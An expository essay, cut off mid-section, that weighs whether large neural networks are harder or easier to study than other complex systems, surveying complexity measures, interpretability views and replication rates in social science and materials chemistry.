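# Reproducibility and interpretability of large neural networks compared with other complex systems

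## The claim that more parts make a system harder to study

A complex system is one with many interacting components, whose behaviour as a whole is hard to predict from the components taken one at a time. A component is any part that affects other parts, such as an atom in a metal, a cell in an animal or a person in a society. Large artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit the description too, with billions of adjustable numbers where a metal has atoms. An old rule of thumb about such systems holds that the more interacting components there are, the less reliably experiments repeat and the less well people understand what is going on. For networks it leads to an argument in four steps:

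1. As the number of interacting components in a system grows, experiments on it repeat less reliably.
2. As that number grows, people also understand the system less well.
3. A large trained network has billions of interacting components.
4. So large trained networks should be among the hardest systems to study.

Large neural networks have billions of components. The question is whether having many components itself makes a system hard to study, or whether it tends to accompany something else that does.

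A rival view is that large neural networks are an exception. They are software, so a researcher can copy one exactly, read every number in it and rerun it as often as she likes, which nobody can do with a mouse or an electorate. If that is what makes a system easy to study, large networks should be among the easiest complex systems.

### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation. Text or an image goes in as a list of numbers, and the list passes through a series of layers. Each artificial neuron in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple fixed function:

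$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $x$'s are the numbers the neuron receives, the $w$'s and $b$ are its parameters (also called weights), and $a$ is its activation for that input. After training, the parameters are fixed, while the activations vary with the input. Language models have other components, but these also do arithmetic on activations and weights.

Training sets a network's parameters automatically, by a procedure called gradient descent. It starts from random values, runs the network on an example and measures the error. For a language model, the error is higher when the network gave less probability to the word that came next. The procedure then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The starting values and the order of the data are random, and a number called the seed determines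 both. Changing only the seed gives a network with different parameters.

Engineers write the procedure that trains a neural network, but they typically don't know how the finished network does any particular task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) sum this up in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*: "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work out the causal steps inside a network. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that such models were inscrutable black boxes.

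Copying is a small example of an ability that can grow during training. Engineers once added a dedicated mechanism to summarising programs so that they could copy unfamiliar names out of an article. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has no such mechanism. Its designers had removed an older feature, recurrence, to make better use of parallel hardware, and the ability to copy appeared in the trained models as a side effect. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) use this case in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* to argue that language models are complex systems in the full sense. Anyone can compute what a single neuron will do with any input, but the whole model shows "emergent" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is hard to predict from the neurons.

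### Why more components might mean more trouble

*The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science* (Sanbonmatsu, Cooley and Butner, 2021) argues directly for the first two steps. It starts from the nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte's ranking of the sciences by rising complexity and falling generality: astronomy, physics, chemistry, biology, sociology.

They argue, roughly, that studies of complex systems are harder to repeat. In a simple system, a cause has a strong effect that is much the same everywhere. As complexity rises, causal connections become weaker, more numerous and more dependent on circumstances, and no two laboratories ever match on all the circumstances. Complex systems are also shaped by their history, so the system may have changed by the time a second laboratory studies it. A political upheaval between two experiments doesn't change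 the temperature at which water freezes, but it may well change the attitudes that a psychologist is measuring. People can even read the published finding and behave differently because of it.

On understanding, they describe a trade-off between generality and precision, in which a theory that covers many varied cases has to use vague concepts. Their example is self-esteem, a concept broad enough to bear on anything from success at work to resistance to persuasion. Psychologists have so produced numerous scales for it, many of which correlate weakly or not at all with one another.

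All of this is plausible as a mechanism, but the evidence for it is limited. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues cite low replication rates in psychology, which many other scientists attribute to poor research practice, and they concede that few if any broad studies have systematically compared effect sizes (how large the measured differences or associations are) across disciplines. Their definition of complexity also includes emergent behaviour and the number and non-linearity of connections between components, as well as the number of components, so a system with a great many components could still score low on the other criteria.

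### Weaver's billiard table

*Science and Complexity* (Weaver, 1948) describes a system that becomes harder to study as parts are added, then easier again. Nineteenth-century physics can predict the motion of one ball on a billiard table very well, and that of two or three with a surprising increase in difficulty. With ten or fifteen balls the problem becomes unmanageable, because following so many variables in detail takes too much labour. With millions of balls on a huge table, the problem gets easier. Nobody can trace a particular ball, but statistical mechanics can estimate how many balls hit a stretch of rail each second, or how far a ball travels on average before a collision. These estimates become more precise as the number of balls increases. A life insurance company relies on the same effect when it estimates how many customers will die without knowing when any particular customer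 will.

The claim is false in its simplest form, because going from fifteen components to several million can make a system easier to deal with. This requires the components to behave in a disordered way. Weaver imagined someone lining the balls up in a row and sending them off on parallel paths so that they never collide. The statistical method then no longer applies, even though the number of balls is the same.

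On this basis, Weaver divided problems into three kinds. Problems of simplicity involve a handful of variables. Problems of disorganised complexity involve a vast number of variables, each of which behaves erratically, and can be studied using averages. Problems of organised complexity fall in between and involve a sizeable number of factors that are interrelated in an orderly way that averaging would lose. Examples include why an evening primrose opens when it does, what the price of wheat depends on, and how a gene expresses itself in the adult organism. Weaver stressed that organisation, more than the moderate number of variables, distinguishes these problems.

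A trained network looks like organised complexity on this scheme, even though its number of components is closer to the billiard table's millions. Before training, its weights are helter-skelter because a random number generator produced them. Training then adjusts them all together until they jointly do a task. Averages over the weights may still be informative, but they can't be expected to show how the network copies a name. Weaver gave no way of measuring organisation, so his scheme can be used to classify the problem a network poses, but not to determine how hard it is.

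### Anderson on laws and wholes

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knows those laws can start from them and reconstruct the world. He arranged the sciences in a hierarchy, from particle physics through chemistry and cell biology to psychology and the social sciences, in which the components of each science obey the laws of the one below. He argued that new properties appear at each level and require new concepts and research, so psychology is not applied biology and biology is not applied chemistry.

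One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogens at the base. The nitrogen can slip through the base to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out, about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, never flips. The symmetry of the underlying laws still allows both forms of the sugar, but a chemist could not correctly predict its behavior from that symmetry alone.

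This supports one version of the argument's second step, that full knowledge of the components is not enough to understand the whole. It does not support the first step, because the sugar molecule has ten times as many atoms as ammonia but a steadier shape.

### Kinds of repetition

"Experiments repeat less reliably" is also ambiguous, because there are several ways to repeat an experiment. Reproducibility, in the broad sense, is the degree to which repeating a procedure gives the same result, so a claim about it needs to specify the procedure. *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (Center for Open Science, 2025) uses "reproducibility" for rerunning the same analysis on the same data, "robustness" for analysing the same data in a different but defensible way, and "replication" for testing the same question on independent data. The Center admits that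 its own usage had been muddled, since some of its "reproducibility projects" collected new data and were therefore replications.

*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (US National Academies, 2019) requires only that a replication's results be consistent with the original results, given the uncertainty inherent in the system, not that they be identical. Passing one kind of credibility test is weak evidence that a claim will pass the others. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reported only weak relations between the different measures in a programme that drew its claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers.

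Each kind has a rough counterpart for networks:

| Kind of repetition | In an experimental science | For a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Same data, same analysis | Run the same weights again on the same input |
| Alternative analysis | Same data, different analysis | Examine the same weights with a different method |
| Replication | New data | Train again with a new seed, then test the new network |

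The rerun needs a little care because a chatbot can answer the same question in different words. The network computes a probability for each possible next word, and the program around it usually draws a word at random. A researcher who records the probabilities can check that a second run gives the same ones. Some fast methods of computation also introduce small variations, which Holtzman and colleagues say engineers can remove if they accept slower computation.

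Training again, unlike running the same network again, produces a second network, much as a breeder can supply a second mouse of the same strain. It corresponds only loosely to replication, because the training text may be the same both times. Suppose someone finds that a certain group of neurons does the copying in one network. Running that network a thousand more times can confirm the finding for those weights, but it can't show that networks of this type copy in that way, just as measuring one mouse a thousand times can't show what is true of mice in general. That requires more networks, and the largest are expensive to train. Holtzman and colleagues build a thought experiment around a model so expensive that no laboratory, including the one that made it, can afford to train it a second time.

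### Repeating a result and understanding it

Understanding a system means being able to explain how it produces its behaviour and predict what it will do when someone alters it. For neural networks, the usual word for this is interpretability. A system can be understood without giving repeatable results, and it can give repeatable results without being understood, but the four-step argument treats reproducibility and understanding as declining together.

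Laboratories with the right refrigeration could produce superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in some materials at very low temperatures, on demand long before physicists understood it. By Anderson's account, physicists took 30 years to explain it after they had all the fundamental laws they needed.

The opening shot in a game of pool is the opposite case. Physicists have what Weaver calls a "beautifully precise theory" of one ball hitting another, and they can use it to work out how heavier balls or a slower cloth would change the general spread. But players can't repeat a break exactly, because a difference too small to see in the angle of the cue grows with every collision and changes where the balls end up.

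### The case that networks are the exception

The main argument for the opposing view is that a model can be rerun exactly. Holtzman and colleagues, who call generative models the easiest complex system to study, give further reasons. A researcher can store the model's complete state at every step of a computation and knows the exact rule that leads from each state to the next. She can change any weight in a copy and leave the original intact, whereas most comparable interventions on a human brain are unethical, illegal and irreversible. Observing the model doesn't disturb it, although her choice of inputs can still bias the results toward what she expects to find. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* contrasts neuroscientists, who can record from a limited number of neurons and have limited control over which ones, with researchers on artificial networks, for whom recording every neuron over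 millions of stimuli is not unusual.

Most of these advantages disappear when the weights are secret. Through a company's interface, a researcher can't inspect the model's state or be sure that today's model is the one she tested last month. Companies also fix behaviour they dislike, often without announcing it, so according to Holtzman and colleagues, one test of a hypothesis can influence the next. This brings back the observer effect for reasons unrelated to how many components the model has.

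Having a network's weights makes experiments on it easy to repeat but helps much less with understanding it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that observations of a network are exact, that experiments on it are "perfectly reproducible", and that a researcher can intervene at any point to arbitrary precision, but that understanding remains elusive. They compare the researcher to a physicist who knows every fundamental particle and force and can measure and move each atom at will. The features that would explain the network's behaviour are generally not single neurons or parameters, so researchers have to posit them and then look for evidence, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

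Holtzman and colleagues are more hopeful, and think that understanding current models is immensely easier than understanding the brain. But they don't expect access to the models to be enough. If every company released all its models tomorrow, they argue, researchers would learn basic facts such as the size of ChatGPT but would still struggle to explain how it writes a short story on almost any subject. They suggest this is partly because nobody can explain how anything, including a person, writes a short story.

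## Ways to measure how complex a system is

Anyone who claims that complex systems are harder to study needs a way to tell which of two systems is more complex. The obvious way is to count components, but there are several other measures, and they often rank systems differently. Wiesner and Ladyman (2019), in *Measuring complexity*, argue that no single number can measure complexity, because it is a collection of features and any one measure captures only some of them.

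### Parts, kinds and interactions

The number of parts in a system depends on what counts as a part. A network with seven billion parameters typically has only a few hundred thousand artificial neurons, so it has far more parts than a city of a million people if each parameter counts as a part, but fewer if each neuron does. There is also no number of parts at which a system becomes complex. Wiesner and Ladyman point out that in a small group of swarming animals, the number of interactions matters more than the number of animals.

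A count of kinds of part separates a heap of identical things from a mixture. Ecologists usually adjust it for how common each kind is. If $p_i$ is the share of the parts that belong to kind $i$, the effective number of kinds is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $H$ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how uncertain someone would be about the kind of a randomly chosen part. Two species in equal numbers give exactly 2. If one of them makes up 99% of the animals, the result is about 1.06. The formula leaves out how different the kinds are, so two species of finch count for as much as a finch and a shark.

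Interactions are easy to count if it's clear which parts affect each other directly. Their strength is harder. A common measure is mutual information, which for two parts $X$ and $Y$ is

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

This measure is zero when the two vary independently. But it measures association, not influence, so it will be above zero for two strangers who listen to the same weather forecast. The weights in a neural network look like measures of interaction strength, but they can mislead too. Many networks use a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In these networks, an engineer can double every weight and the bias going into a neuron, halve every weight coming out of it, and get exactly the same output.

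### Degrees of freedom

The effective degrees of freedom of a system are the fewest independent quantities needed to determine the behaviour of interest to a chosen accuracy. A swinging pendulum may contain $10^{23}$ atoms, but its angle and speed are enough to predict the swing.

The number of variables needed to predict a system's behaviour depends on which behaviour is being predicted, and it need not be small. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that it is small for brains. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and keep almost no trace of their past. Each brain cell, by contrast, may be unique and may have a memory that goes back to the animal's birth.

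### Description length

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$, written as a string of symbols, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros. A million coin flips almost always need a program of about a million bits, because no program can be much shorter than the list itself. Pure noise therefore gets the highest score, which isn't what most people mean by complex. No general procedure can compute $K(x)$, although compressing a file gives an upper limit.

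The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd proposed effective complexity to deal with the noise. They define it, in plain language, as "the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities". The formal version uses an ensemble $E$, which is a list of possible objects with a probability for each:

$$\text{EC}(x) = \min\{K(E)\; :\; -\log_2 \Pr\nolimits_E(x) \approx H(E),\;\; K(E) + H(E) \approx K(x)\}$$

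The effective complexity of $x$ counts only the bits that describe the ensemble $E$. $x$ must be a typical member of $E$, and describing $E$ and then picking out $x$ must take about as many bits as describing $x$ directly. For the results of a million coin flips, $E$ can be "a fair coin, flipped a million times", which takes very few bits to state, so the effective complexity is close to zero. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, prove that incompressible strings are in general effectively simple, and that some strings have an effective complexity close to their full length.

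Without the second condition, everything would score near zero, because every string of a given length is a typical member of the ensemble of all strings of that length, and that ensemble is easy to describe. Gell-Mann and Lloyd thought this condition wasn't enough and also wanted to restrict which ensembles are allowed. *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (2010) quotes their reason: "If we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!" The score therefore depends partly on the model someone chooses, or on the "eye of the beholder", as *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019) puts it.

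Effective complexity also ignores a program's running time, which can be enormous even when the program is short. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) criticises the measure for giving some highly organised objects a low value for this reason.

### Sensitivity to starting conditions

In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start grows exponentially. If $\delta_0$ is the initial gap between two copies of a system, the gap after time $t$ is roughly

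$$|\delta(t)| \approx |\delta_0|\, e^{\lambda t}$$

until it is as large as the system allows. The number $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value means chaos. This has little to do with the number of parts. The logistic map, $x_{t+1} = r x_t (1 - x_t)$, is a simple model of the size of one animal population. With $r = 4$ the gap doubles at each step on average, so a difference of one part in a million takes over the prediction after about 20 steps. That is one variable and one line of algebra. Wiesner and Ladyman treat chaos and complexity as two distinct phenomena, and note that a chaotic pendulum need not have any of the features of a complex system.

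### Four systems compared

In the table below, (e) marks an estimate.

| Measure | Grain of salt | Nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* | Network with 7 billion parameters | City of a million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | $10^{18}$ atoms (e) | 302 neurons | 7 billion parameters, or a few hundred thousand neurons (e) | 1 million people |
| Kinds of part | 2 | about 120 classes of neuron (e) | about 10 kinds of operation (e) | hundreds of occupations (e) |
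| Interactions | $4 \times 10^{18}$ neighbouring pairs (e) | about 7,000 connections (e) | about 7 billion weights (e) | $10^8$ pairs of acquaintances (e) |
| Effective degrees of freedom | under 10, for the grain as a whole (e) | unknown | unknown, at most 7 billion | undefined until someone picks a behaviour |
| Kolmogorov length | $10^{19}$ bits (e) | at most $10^5$ bits, wiring only (e) | at most $10^{11}$ bits (e) | at most $4 \times 10^9$ bits, acquaintances only (e) |
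| Effective complexity | at most $10^4$ bits (e) | unknown, at most $10^5$ bits (e) | unknown, at most $10^{11}$ bits (e) | unknown, at most $4 \times 10^9$ bits (e) |
| Sensitivity to starting conditions | high for one atom, near zero for the grain (e) | unknown | undefined for a single run, which has a fixed number of steps | unknown, since nobody can restart a city |

The salt is a cube 0.3 millimetres across, and its Kolmogorov length comes from the measured entropy of salt, about 12 bits for each pair of ions at room temperature. The network stores each parameter in 16 bits. For the worm and the city, the lengths cover only a list of connections, with 200 acquaintances per person in the city. A description of every atom in either would be far longer.

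Salt has the most parts, followed by the network, the city and the worm. The city has the most kinds of parts, followed by the worm, the network and salt. Salt has the longest exact description of the four but probably the shortest description of its regularities, because a page about the crystal lattice, the size and the temperature covers nearly everything except the random motion of the atoms. Some measures are designed to rate systems like this as simple. For example, *A Statistical Measure of Complexity* (2010) uses a formula that gives zero for both a perfect crystal and an ideal gas.

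If salt is easy to study because it's simple, then simplicity can't be measured by counting parts, since even a grain of salt contains a huge number of atoms. A large neural network ranks near the top on counts of parts and interactions, and near the bottom on kinds of part. Nobody knows where it ranks on effective complexity, which is probably the measure closest to what people mean by "complex".

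### The recipe, the data or the weights

The complexity of a neural network is hard to measure partly because there are at least three things to measure. Lillicrap and Kording point out that under 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They say that researchers understand the code well enough to teach it, but not the trained network.

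They put the difference down to compressibility. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. They argue that recognising objects is also hard to compress, because it depends on arbitrary facts about the world. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and one in a famous song is red. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a system can only know them by storing them.

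The code, weights and training text of a language model with seven billion parameters differ greatly in size. A hundred lines of code take up about 30,000 bits, and the weights take up about $10^{11}$ bits. Uncompressed, eight trillion characters of training text would take up hundreds of times more space than the weights.

The recipe alone is the wrong thing to measure for a particular network, because the same code can train one network on chess games and another on French novels, and the two will have little in common. The recipe, the data and the seed together determine the weights, apart from small variations in the computation, but for a language model this description is longer than the model itself.

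Lillicrap and Kording's explanation does not fit Go well. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the program that beat the world's best players, learned entirely by playing against itself, so the code, the rules and the seed are enough to reproduce its weights. Those weights are therefore simple by Kolmogorov's measure, even though no person can read a strategy off them. The short description is useless to a reader because running it takes a vast amount of computation. The arbitrary facts of the world can't explain why a Go network is hard to understand, though they may explain why a network that knows about balloons is hard to compress.

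Organisms differ in whether their genome holds more information than the wiring of their nervous system. The human genome holds at most 6 billion bits, by Lillicrap and Kording's figure, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so a description of the wiring would be much longer than the genome. In the worm *C. elegans*, the genome is longer. It has about 100 million letters, or 200 million bits, while the wiring diagram takes at most $10^5$ bits, although the genome also has to encode the rest of the worm.

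Which of the three to measure depends on the question. If the question is whether people can explain what one network does, the finished weights are the right object to measure, because they determine the network's behavior. The recipe and the data matter when the question is whether a second laboratory will get a similar network. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists change the question and ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

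### Counting assumptions

*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (Scorzato, 2024) measures a model by its epistemic complexity, roughly the length of all the assumptions needed to reproduce its predictions. For a theory in physics, these are a few equations, some parameter values and the background science. For a deep network, Scorzato counts the initial parameters and the training data as well as the training recipe, because nobody has found simple rules that make the outcome of training independent of such details. If someone found such rules, the measure would include them instead of the details.

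An old objection to any measure of this kind is that a clever choice of language can make every theory short. Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and we call the number its last layer computes for a picture "p-dogness". The whole network then reduces to one rule with one parameter, which answers "dog" if p-dogness is above one half. Scorzato replies that a description has to connect to things people can measure. Researchers can often move the network from near-certainty about one answer to near-certainty about the other by changing a picture too slightly for anyone to see. He argues that p-dogness therefore cannot be measured by looking at pictures, so the short rule is not a valid description.

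The reply rules out only this shortcut. A short, measurable description may still exist, and Scorzato says that finding one would be a significant achievement. His measure is an estimate based on the shortest known formulation.

He then identifies interpretability with the inverse of epistemic complexity. On this view, interpretability doesn't require anyone to follow every step of a calculation. The best scientific theories often require millions of computer operations that no expert could reproduce by hand, but a few equations determine all of them. Lillicrap and Kording could say the same of a network and its 100 lines of code. The disagreement is about whether the details that the code leaves open, such as the seed, affect what the network learns. Researchers can test this by training the same network many times.

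### How parameter counts can overstate complexity

Scientists also call models "simple" in more than one sense. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two. A model is parsimonious by constraints if it could fit only a few patterns of data, and parsimonious by components if it has few meaningful parts, such as causes or variables. The two often go together, because an extra adjustable part usually lets a model fit more patterns. But a model can have many parts and still fit few patterns if the parts aren't adjustable. For example, quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged matter, has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions.

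Something similar happens to a network when training ends. Until then, its seven billion parameters can take any values, and it can fit a huge range of data. Afterwards it has the same number of parameters but no flexibility, since it always gives the same probabilities for a given text. Dubova and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether to assess a class of models or one fitted instance, and whether to assess it before or after fitting. They also distinguish the number of parameters, which normally depends only on the model, from the effective number, which also depends on the data.

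A network's parameter count can overstate the complexity of the function it computes. Suppose a toy network multiplies its input $x$ by one weight and then by another, so that its output is $w_1 w_2 x$. It has two parameters, but only their product affects the output. Weights of 2 and 3 give the same output as weights of 1 and 6 for every input, so no amount of input-output data could distinguish the two pairs.

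The local learning coefficient, from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, extends this idea to networks of any size. Take all the weight settings near the trained one whose error is within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error nearby, and call their volume $V(\varepsilon)$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and ignoring a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

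Here $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (not the Lyapunov exponent). If all $d$ parameters matter independently, $\lambda = d/2$, so $2\lambda$ serves as an effective number of parameters. With squared error, the good settings of two independent weights form a small disc. Its area is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$ and the effective number is 2. In the toy network, the good settings form a thin strip along a curve. The strip's width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and the effective number is 1.

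The coefficient also helps in choosing between models. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for this, penalises a model in proportion to $\frac{d}{2} \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of data points. Watanabe's theory replaces $d/2$ with $\lambda$, so a network with many redundant parameters receives a much smaller penalty. This may be part of why large networks predict well. Scorzato remarks that they succeed despite having vastly more parameters than training examples, which statisticians traditionally considered hopeless.

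Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a large language model, so researchers estimate it by randomly moving the weights around near their trained values and recording how much the error rises. The estimate can change with the settings they use for these random moves.

A cruder measure of a network's complexity is how far it can be compressed. Lillicrap and Kording cite SqueezeNet, an image classifier that matched the well-known AlexNet with a fiftieth of the parameters. A parameter count can therefore overstate a network's complexity by a large factor. But they add that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, don't readily shrink below about 100,000 free parameters, and that people can't understand even the compressed versions in any meaningful sense.

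### Whether a network qualifies as a complex system

Ladyman and Wiesner use a checklist to judge whether a system is complex. The system must have many elements, many interactions, disorder, feedback, and openness to its environment, which they also call non-equilibrium. It must also show at least one product of complexity, such as self-organisation, nonlinearity, robustness or memory.

There is a reasonable case that a network in training passes. It has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and up to billions of weights between them. Data and error signals keep arriving from outside, so it is open. Each weight changes by an amount that depends on the signals at its two ends:

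$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\, a_i\, \delta_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation that neuron $i$ sends forward, $\delta_j$ is the error signal at neuron $j$, and $\eta$ is a small constant. How two neurons interact therefore depends on what passed between them earlier, which is feedback in Wiesner and Ladyman's sense. As for products, the equations are nonlinear, and a network usually keeps working after someone deletes a small fraction of its neurons.

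The case that neural networks are complex systems is weakest on disorder. Wiesner and Ladyman mostly describe disorder as randomness or lack of correlation, so the random starting weights and the random order of the data are probably better evidence of it than decentralised control. Control is also only partly decentralised. Each neuron can change without information about how the others are about to change, but training adjusts every weight to reduce one overall error. Wiesner and Ladyman contrast the traffic lanes of ants, which organise themselves, with the checkout lines in a supermarket, which a central system manages, and training has something of both.

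The openness condition also has critics. *Comment on "Simple Measure of Complexity"* uses counterexamples to argue against equating complexity with being out of equilibrium, since systems in equilibrium can have complex structure and systems out of equilibrium can be simple.

A network is harder to classify once training stops, because its weights are fixed and nothing that passes between two neurons affects how they interact next time. A chatbot uses each word it writes as input for the next, which is feedback in a computational sense that Wiesner and Ladyman mention. A network that labels a single photograph has no feedback even in that sense, unless its design includes loops. Without feedback, it isn't a complex system by the checklist, even if it has a billion weights that nobody can explain.

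## How often results repeat in materials science, biology and social science

The first step of the four-step argument is that experiments repeat less reliably as the number of interacting components grows. Large projects in several sciences have checked how often some results repeat by following old recipes again, testing old questions on new data, or comparing measurements from many laboratories. Their headline figures range from 10% for one crystal to about half for social science. The projects counted different things, so comparing these figures wouldn't reliably show a trend.

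### Three measures

The most common measure is the share of replications that are statistically significant in the original direction. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect ($p < 0.05$). For $N$ replications, the share is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,p_i < 0.05 \text{ and } \operatorname{sign}(r_i^{\text{rep}}) = \operatorname{sign}(r_i^{\text{orig}})\,\right]$$

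where $r_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $r_i^{\text{rep}}$ are the original effect and the replication effect, and the bracket counts as 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. This works for almost any kind of study. But it treats $p = 0.049$ and $p = 0.051$ as opposites, and it depends on how many people or mice the replicators used as well as on the effect.

Another measure is the ratio of the effect sizes:

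$$R = \frac{\text{effect in the replication}}{\text{effect in the original study}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the repeat study found an effect as large as the original, 0 means it found no effect, and a negative value means the effect reversed. Social scientists often express effects as a correlation, $r$, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no association. Biologists are more likely to use the percentage difference between a treated and an untreated group. The ratio can depend on the scale used, so ratios from different fields aren't always comparable.

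Between-laboratory variation needs no original result at all. If several laboratories follow the same protocol, the result from laboratory $j$ is

$$y_j = \mu + u_j + e_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over laboratories, $u_j$ is laboratory $j$'s difference from that average due to factors specific to that laboratory, and $e_j$ is the chance error from a limited sample. The between-laboratory variation is the standard deviation of the $u_j$, usually written $\tau$. If $\tau$ is zero, the laboratories differ only by chance. When the outcome is yes or no, such as whether the right crystal formed, researchers can simply count the laboratories that got each result.

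### How the criterion moves the answer

Suppose a study of 50 people finds a correlation of 0.30, and a replication with 500 people finds 0.10. The replication succeeds by one test because its result is significant in the original direction ($p \approx 0.03$). It also succeeds by a second test because 0.10 falls inside the original study's 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.53, the range of values reasonably compatible with the original data. But it fails a third test because the original 0.30 falls outside the replication's interval of 0.01 to 0.19. If the replication had found the same 0.10 with only 200 people, the result would not have been significant ($p \approx 0.16$), and it would have failed the first test too.

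The same thing happens with real data. SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) is a programme on the credibility of social and behavioural science, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its replication team, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, judged replications of 164 papers by thirteen yes-or-no criteria. The success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. Seven of the thirteen show where the spread comes from:

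| Criterion | The replication succeeds if | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | the original and new data, pooled, are significant in the original direction | 74.8% |
| Small telescopes | its effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a one-in-three chance of detecting | 69% |
| Prediction interval | its effect lies in the range expected from the uncertainty of both studies | 51% |
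| Significance | it is significant in the original direction | 49.3% |
| Original's interval | its effect lies in the original study's 95% confidence interval | 39% |
| Bayes factor | the new data favour an effect over no effect by more than 10 to 1 | 35% |
| Replication's interval | the original effect lies in its own 95% confidence interval | 28.6% |

Pooling each replication with the original study gives the highest rate because it counts the original evidence again, and SCORE selected only claims with positive results. The confidence-interval tests are strict partly because they also count a replication as a failure if its effect is much larger than the original effect. The criteria also don't all apply to the same papers. One, which sets aside inconclusive cases, could be used on only 108 of the 164 papers.

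Tyner and colleagues also found a median correlation of 0.51 between pairs of criteria, so a paper often passes one reasonable criterion and fails another. The replicators' opinion of whether a finding had replicated correlated at 0.98 with statistical significance, which suggests that most of them judged by the $p$-value alone.

SCORE's estimate for the same papers varied by 46 percentage points depending on the criterion, so a gap of 20 points between two fields means little if the projects used different criteria.

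### Ten attempts at the same crystal

Metal–organic frameworks are crystals in which organic molecules, called linkers, connect clusters of metal atoms. Their pores can trap gas, so chemists hope to use them to capture carbon dioxide, among other uses. The same clusters and linkers can often assemble into several different structures of similar energy, and a chemist usually wants a phase-pure sample, which contains only one of them.

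In *How Reproducible is the Synthesis of Zr–Porphyrin Metal–Organic Frameworks?* (2024), Boström, Emmerling and colleagues had ten research groups try to make two of these frameworks, PCN-222 and PCN-224, from zirconium clusters and porphyrin linkers. Every group received the same detailed instructions, taken from the published recipes and scaled up to yield more material. The lead laboratory first checked that it could make pure samples with the scaled-up recipes. The groups were told to mix zirconium chloride, the porphyrin and benzoic acid in a solvent, heat the mixture at 120 °C for 48 hours (24 for PCN-224), and wash the product. Each group then sent half its product to the lead laboratory, which identified the crystals from how they scattered X-rays.

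One of the ten attempts to make PCN-222 produced a phase-pure sample. Three produced no PCN-222. Of those three, one was mostly non-crystalline, one was a pure sample of a different framework, and one was a crystal that matched no known framework in this family. On average across the ten samples, PCN-222 made up 38% of the crystalline material.

Three groups made phase-pure samples with the general structure of PCN-224, but the linkers in all three samples were disordered. In true PCN-224, the linkers alternate in a checkerboard pattern. The success rate is 30% if the disordered form counts and 0% if it doesn't.

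The instructions specified the solvent, temperature, time and concentration, but not the vial size, reagent purity or room humidity. The groups worked in climates from desert to humid subtropical. Boström and colleagues stress that they measured the spread in outcomes and did not test whether the original recipes were valid.

The result supports only limited conclusions about materials in general. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Chemists also already knew that syntheses of this family of frameworks gave different products on different occasions, so the family is closer to a known problem case than to a typical material.

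### Measuring a material that already exists

Results for a framework can vary because of how it is made or how it is measured. A standard measurement is the adsorption isotherm, which shows how much gas a material takes up at each pressure at a fixed temperature. Commercial instruments make this measurement, and the chemical engineer David Sholl says people in his field consider it "almost foolproof".

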